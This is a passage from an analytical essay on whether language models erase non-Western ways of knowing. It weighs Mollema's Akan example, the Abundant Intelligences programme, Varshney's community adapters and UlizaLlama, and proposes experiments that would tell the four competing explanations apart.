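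Schmer-Galunder calls her conclusion "not a roadmap but a reorientation". She acknowledges that anthropologists once classified colonised peoples for the convenience of their rulers, and she thinks AI alignment is now about where anthropology was in 1920. The habit of imposing outside categories is hard to break, as one of her own seven concepts shows. "Cargo cult" is a label that outsiders gave to religious movements in Melanesia, and many anthropologists now avoid it.

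### One way of knowing for everyone

A developer could ask a community what a good answer looks like and still build a system that treats one way of knowing as the standard for all the others. On the *universality view*, this is the underlying cause of the harm, and the system will apply the same standard to any data the developer adds.

Mollema gives the most detailed version. He calls the process *generative hermeneutical erasure*, and it has five steps:

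1. Colonial rule placed European languages and concepts above local ones, and the text on the internet still reflects this.
2. A model trained on that text answers ordinary questions with the concepts that are most common in it.
3. The answers come without a visible standpoint, so they look like plain fact. Mollema calls this a "view from nowhere".
4. People come to rely on such answers to learn and to explain things.
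5. Concepts that the answers leave out lose their place in everyday thought, until people can no longer use them to make sense of their lives.

The last step draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared some of our beliefs to the hinges of a door because our questions and doubts depend on them staying fixed. If a community loses a concept of this kind, its members also lose the questions that depended on it.

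Mollema's main example is the Akan people of Ghana. In Akan thought, *okra* is what gives life to the body, and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance that children receive from their father. In July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions, including "What gives life to the body?" and "How does fatherhood shape children?" None of the answers used an Akan concept. Mollema doesn't want a chatbot to give everyone Akan answers, but he objects that it will explain *ntoro* when asked about it and won't use the concept to explain anything else. Training on more text about *ntoro* might improve the chatbot's definition without changing its answer about fatherhood.

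Four questions to one chatbot are weak evidence, and an answer about *okra* would confuse a user in Leeds who asked what gives life to the body. Asking in Twi, the most widely spoken form of Akan, or saying that the user is Akan would be a better test. Mollema reports neither, so his example fits the retrieval view just as well.

He also cites research by Atari and colleagues, in which ChatGPT was asked to pair related words. Given "bread", "lettuce" and "oven", people in rich Western countries tend to pair bread with lettuce, because both are food. People elsewhere more often pair bread with the oven that bakes it. ChatGPT leaned strongly toward the Western kind of answer. This is more interesting than a wrong answer about festivals, because neither pairing is a mistake and no fact is missing. But this tendency can also come from the mix of texts in the training data, so the result doesn't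 rule out the missing-data view.

Another example fits Mollema's theory badly. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused to explain who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is. Presumably this was deliberate censorship of a famous name, whereas the process Mollema describes is supposed to work through statistics and affect what is rare. The refusal does illustrate his point that the dominant way of knowing need not be Western.

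The fourth and fifth steps are predictions. Mollema cites no study that followed a community to see whether its concepts fell out of use, and he calls for such research. The autocomplete experiment measured changes in Indian participants' essays, but not in their thinking afterwards.

### Do users have to believe it?

An obvious objection to the fourth step is that users need not take a chatbot's answers at face value. Mollema gives two replies when he discusses a related harm, damage to people's ability to inquire. First, people need some reason to doubt, and a chatbot that is right about the capital of France gives them little reason to doubt it on other common topics. Second, most people want a short, clear answer quickly and lack the time or the habit to check it as a scholar would. He says this doesn't make users passive and only describes where they are vulnerable.

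Both replies are claims about how people behave, and he offers no data for either. They also apply better to some users than to others. An Akan grandmother has good reason to find an answer about fatherhood incomplete, but her twelve-year-old grandson may not, and a pupil in Canada certainly won't, so any erasure will probably happen between generations.

Mollema could have made a stronger reply. Doubt protects people from false claims, but if someone asks what gives life to the body, an answer about heartbeat and oxygen isn't false. A careful user could check every sentence, find each one correct, and still learn nothing about *okra*.

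He also considers the objection that cultures overlap. For example, drivers everywhere know to fill the tank when the fuel gauge points to E. He replies that shared ideas like this are safe because they are common in the training data, while ideas that a culture doesn't share with the dominant one disappear.

Adding a list of perspectives to each answer may not solve the problem. Mazzocchi (2022) defends plural ways of knowing in *Valuing Epistemic Heritage without Embracing Relativism*, where he discusses the familiar idea that there is one world and many cultural representations of it. He notes that under this idea every culture is granted dignity, but usually only one is credited with being able to see that the world is this way. A chatbot's statement that "different cultures understand fatherhood differently" has the same flaw, because it treats the Akan view as a cultural belief and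 the biological account as plain fact.

### Abundant Intelligences

If cultural harm comes from how developers understand knowledge, one response is to start from a different understanding. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024), in *Abundant intelligences*, argue that AI has "an epistemology problem", meaning that its builders recognise too few ways of knowing. They object to a well-known definition of intelligence by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition places intelligence in a single agent, whereas many Indigenous traditions place it in relationships among people, land and other beings.

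They also list assumptions they find in ordinary software, such as that each user is an individual who puts their own well-being first, and that text can be separated from its context. A chatbot that answers a question about moving abroad with a list of personal pros and cons is relying on the first assumption. Even if its training data included every fact about the user's community, its answer could still leave out the question of who would look after her parents.

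The criticism of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence has less to do with chatbots than it seems, because developers can train a language model to predict text and then to please raters without defining intelligence. Lewis and colleagues also point out that Legg and Hutter drew on a 1994 statement that ranked racial groups by average IQ. That is a good reason to examine the definition closely, but it doesn't by itself make the definition unusable.

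Their programme, Abundant Intelligences, is due to run for six years and involves 48 researchers and collaborators in Canada, the United States and New Zealand. Local groups work with nearby Indigenous communities. In Hawaiʻi, researchers want to build a tool that helps people make decisions about soil. Existing agricultural software is mostly designed to raise yields. Their tool would combine laboratory data with the history of the land as Hawaiian practices record it, to support a relationship in which people also care for the soil. The community's way of knowing would therefore affect the tool's purpose as well as its contents.

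The method has six stages, from listening to the community to using the finished technology in the community's daily life. The third stage is to "formalize" the knowledge, which means identifying its main concepts and relationships and encoding them in machine-readable form. But Lewis and colleagues say that Indigenous knowledge is often held in songs, dances and stories and is hard to abstract. If adding knowledge to a computer always distorts it, the distortion should appear at the third stage. The researchers acknowledge the difficulty and rely on knowledge holders to supervise the work. The programme leaves most of its technical work to the fifth and sixth years, so the 2024 paper sets out plans and reports no results.

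### Varshney's open models

In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023) proposes an approach that developers could build sooner. Varshney, a researcher at IBM, objects that a few AI companies treat their own idea of right and wrong as valid everywhere, which he calls *moral absolutism*. Companies say they want models to be helpful, harmless and honest. He asks to whom a model is helpful or harmless, and in what way it is honest.

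He sets four requirements. Models must be open enough for others to retrain them. Values must come from the communities that will use a model. Those values may take forms other than commandments, such as stories or dance. And communities must be able to afford the methods.

The idea of plural moral sources comes from Hindu thought, which distinguishes duties that everyone shares (*sādhāraṇa-dharma*) from duties that depend on a person's situation (*viśeṣa-dharma*). Telling the truth is a shared duty, but a doctor may lie to spare a patient a dangerous shock. Varshney's design imitates this by turning each community's values into an adapter. The adapters are kept in a public library, and communities can revise them. As a conversation proceeds, a controller picks the adapters that suit the context.

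Varshney gives UlizaLlama as an example of what openness allows. Jacaranda Health, a health organisation in East Africa, took Meta's open model Llama 2 and trained it further on 322 million tokens of Swahili. It then fine-tuned the model to answer questions about healthcare, farming and other local concerns, as a step toward a service for pregnant women and new mothers. The added Swahili was equal to about 0.016% of the roughly 2 trillion tokens Meta had used to train Llama 2. Such a small addition can still have a large effect because it comes last, but Varshney gives no test results.

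UlizaLlama shows that an organisation close to its users can adapt an open model without asking its maker, but not that the adapted model contains a different way of knowing. A woman who asks in Swahili about swollen hands late in pregnancy needs to hear about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. That answer comes from the same medicine as the English one, and it may be exactly what she wants.

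Varshney's reasoning can also be used against his own design. He dismisses custom versions of closed chatbots as superficial because customers can only adjust what the company permits, and he compares them to modern Hindu reform movements that defended their tradition in the terms of Western religion. But an adapter leaves the original weights in place, and in most open models those weights come from the same kind of web text. Engineers would still have to turn each story into training examples, and the controller would need some score to learn which adapter works best. His design therefore answers the question of who sets a model's values well, but it only partly answers the universality view, which also concerns the underlying concepts.

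In *Pluriversality of Knowledge in the Age of AI*, a talk published by Bot Populi, Ricaurte (2025) calls openness one of the three traps of AI, along with universality and monoculture. She once campaigned for open knowledge, but now thinks that open data mostly make it easier for companies to take what they want. A public library of adapters would let any company download a community's moral stories in a convenient form. Te Hiku's licence, which requires people to ask first, would be safer.

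It also matters who speaks for the community. The duties in *viśeṣa-dharma* depend partly on a person's station, and people have used that idea to justify caste. Varshney acknowledges the oppression of Dalits and tribal peoples, and admits that his description of Hinduism may be idyllic. He replies that caste can be separated from the tradition. That may be true of the philosophy, but nothing in his design requires whoever creates an adapter to separate the two.

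### What each view predicts

The four views imply different results if a developer adds text by local people, gives the model more context, or lets the community set the criteria for training and selecting models. None of the researchers spells out all of these predictions, so the table is a reconstruction.

| View | Local text added | Context given | Community sets the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
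| Missing data | Large improvement | Little change where text is missing | Gaps become visible, but closing them takes more text |
| Retrieval | Small improvement | Large improvement | Little change beyond what context achieves |
| Definition | Quiz scores rise more than members' satisfaction | Naming a country does little, describing the situation does more | Large improvement, some of which quizzes miss |
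| Universality | More local facts, still explained in outside terms | Local concepts appear on request and vanish afterwards | Small improvement unless the community also decides what the system is for |

Experiments with added data mostly don't show which of the four views is right. Web material about South Korea improved one model's score on a cultural quiz, as the missing-data view predicts. But nobody denies that a model can learn more facts, and a quiz doesn't measure whose terms the model uses to explain them. Sahu and colleagues' disappointing results with translated prompts aren't evidence against any of the views, because the experiment added no local text.

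Adding context to the prompt has produced the clearest results. In Veselovsky and colleagues' tests, naming the country greatly raised the share of local answers, so the retrieval view is right on those questions. The retrieval view does less well on everyday norms. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, recent models underestimated the differences between societies even when the prompt named the societies. Perhaps the models had never learned those norms, or a country's name is too crude a context, as Orlowski and colleagues would say. Naming a country also made the models' stories more stereotyped. The definition view predicts this, but so does the missing-data view if outsiders wrote most of the training text about that country.

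There is less evidence on community criteria. In the South Asian workshops, participants objected to pictures that a fact-checker would have passed, which supports the definition view's claim that standard tests miss a lot. But the researchers did not retrain the image models to meet the participants' criteria, so the workshops don't show whether that would have helped.

The best support for the universality view comes from Sarvam-M, an Indian model. When it was given the writer's identity, its suggestions became Indian in content but not in style. However, its builders started from a model made outside India, and may have had too little Indian prose to change that model's style.

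All four views can explain the most common finding, that models fall back on American or European answers when a question gives no context. The cause could be the amount of American text, a failure to use what the model knows about other places, tests that reward the American answer, or a system that treats American life as the norm.

A better experiment could separate the effects of data and framing. Suppose a developer pays Akan speakers to write about their lives, then trains one copy of a model on their text and another on the same amount of unrelated text in Twi. Both copies then answer questions about fatherhood, illness and death, with and without a statement that the user is Akan. The researchers score the answers with a quiz and ask a varied group of Akan judges to assess them.

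If the new text raises both the quiz scores and the judges' ratings, that supports the missing-data view. If the other copy does equally well when given the context, that supports the retrieval view. If the quiz scores rise but the judges remain unhappy, the problem is one of definition or universality. The developer could then train the model on the judges' own criteria. If the judges still found that the model treated *ntoro* as a curiosity and biology as the real explanation, the universality view would look much stronger, though a better training method might still prove it wrong.

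### Could any configuration succeed?

Some criticism of AI suggests a stronger claim, that no choice of data, training, instructions or tests can make a language model fair to other ways of knowing. As an argument, it might go like this:

1. Every configuration has to turn knowledge into text or numbers that a model can process.
2. This separates the knowledge from the people, places and purposes that give it meaning.
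3. A system that offers what is left to everyone as knowledge overrides the original.
4. Therefore every configuration commits epistemic violence.

Few of the critics go this far. Mollema expects local models and fine-tuning to help, because even a small push against erasure makes it less likely. Lewis and colleagues are trying to build an alternative. Ricaurte comes closest, doubting that even a new business model would fundamentally change things, because she traces the harm to Western racial supremacy and its continuing colonial methods. If she is right, the obstacle is political power, which has little to do with premise 1.

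Premise 2 is partly true. A written account of a ceremony is not the same as the ceremony, and some communities have good reason not to write theirs down. Premise 3 is weaker, because an answer can identify whose account it gives and what it leaves out. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) argues that no system can be neutral, since all knowledge comes from some standpoint, and that developers should make the standpoint visible and open to challenge. Such an answer still loses something, but it doesn't have to override anyone.

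Anyone who defends the strong claim should say in advance what would count against it. If an answer without *ntoro* is erasure and an answer with *ntoro* is absorption, no result could. Three other results would be fairer tests. Akan judges who disagree with one another might still agree, over several years, that a model uses their concepts where an Akan speaker would. Young people who use chatbots every day might know and use those concepts as much as those who don't. The community might have the power to shut the model down and choose to keep it. Te Hiku's transcription program comes close to meeting the third test, since Māori control it, but it only transcribes what speakers say. No chatbot experiment has tested for results like these, so the strong claim remains neither proved nor refuted.

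### Encyclopedias, translation and schools

The argument for the strong claim would also imply that encyclopedias destroy the ideas they describe, because premises 2 and 3 apply to them too: they take knowledge out of its setting and offer it to everyone in a neutral voice. Yet Mollema takes his definition of *ntoro* from Wikipedia, and his readers learn enough from it to see what a chatbot leaves out. They could not do this if Wikipedia had destroyed the idea.

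Translation raises the same difficulty. Ricaurte holds that a complete translation is impossible because each language is a world of its own. She then explains to English readers that Spanish has a plural word, *saberes*, which covers several forms of wisdom, and her explanation works even though it is incomplete. Translators routinely lose some meaning without committing violence, especially when they sign their work and mark what they could not translate.

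Schools have done far worse than either. Canada's residential schools set out to destroy Indigenous languages. But in New Zealand, Māori families opened preschools in the 1980s where the children heard only Māori, and these helped save the language. Both kinds of school took children out of the home and taught them in groups, but they differed in who ran them and what they were for.

Someone could consistently accept all this and condemn encyclopedias and translation too. But the complaint would then not be specific to language models, and it would leave people who speak different languages with no acceptable way to learn from one another.

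A more modest defence is that chatbots do the same kind of harm as encyclopedias, but more of it. A few companies supply answers to hundreds of millions of people. An encyclopedia article is public, so an Akan reader can find an error and dispute it openly, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each user in private. A child may also ask a chatbot the question she would once have asked her grandmother. These are good reasons to expect more harm, but they depend on things people could change: who controls the system, whether outsiders can inspect and correct its answers, and whether it sends the child back to her grandmother.
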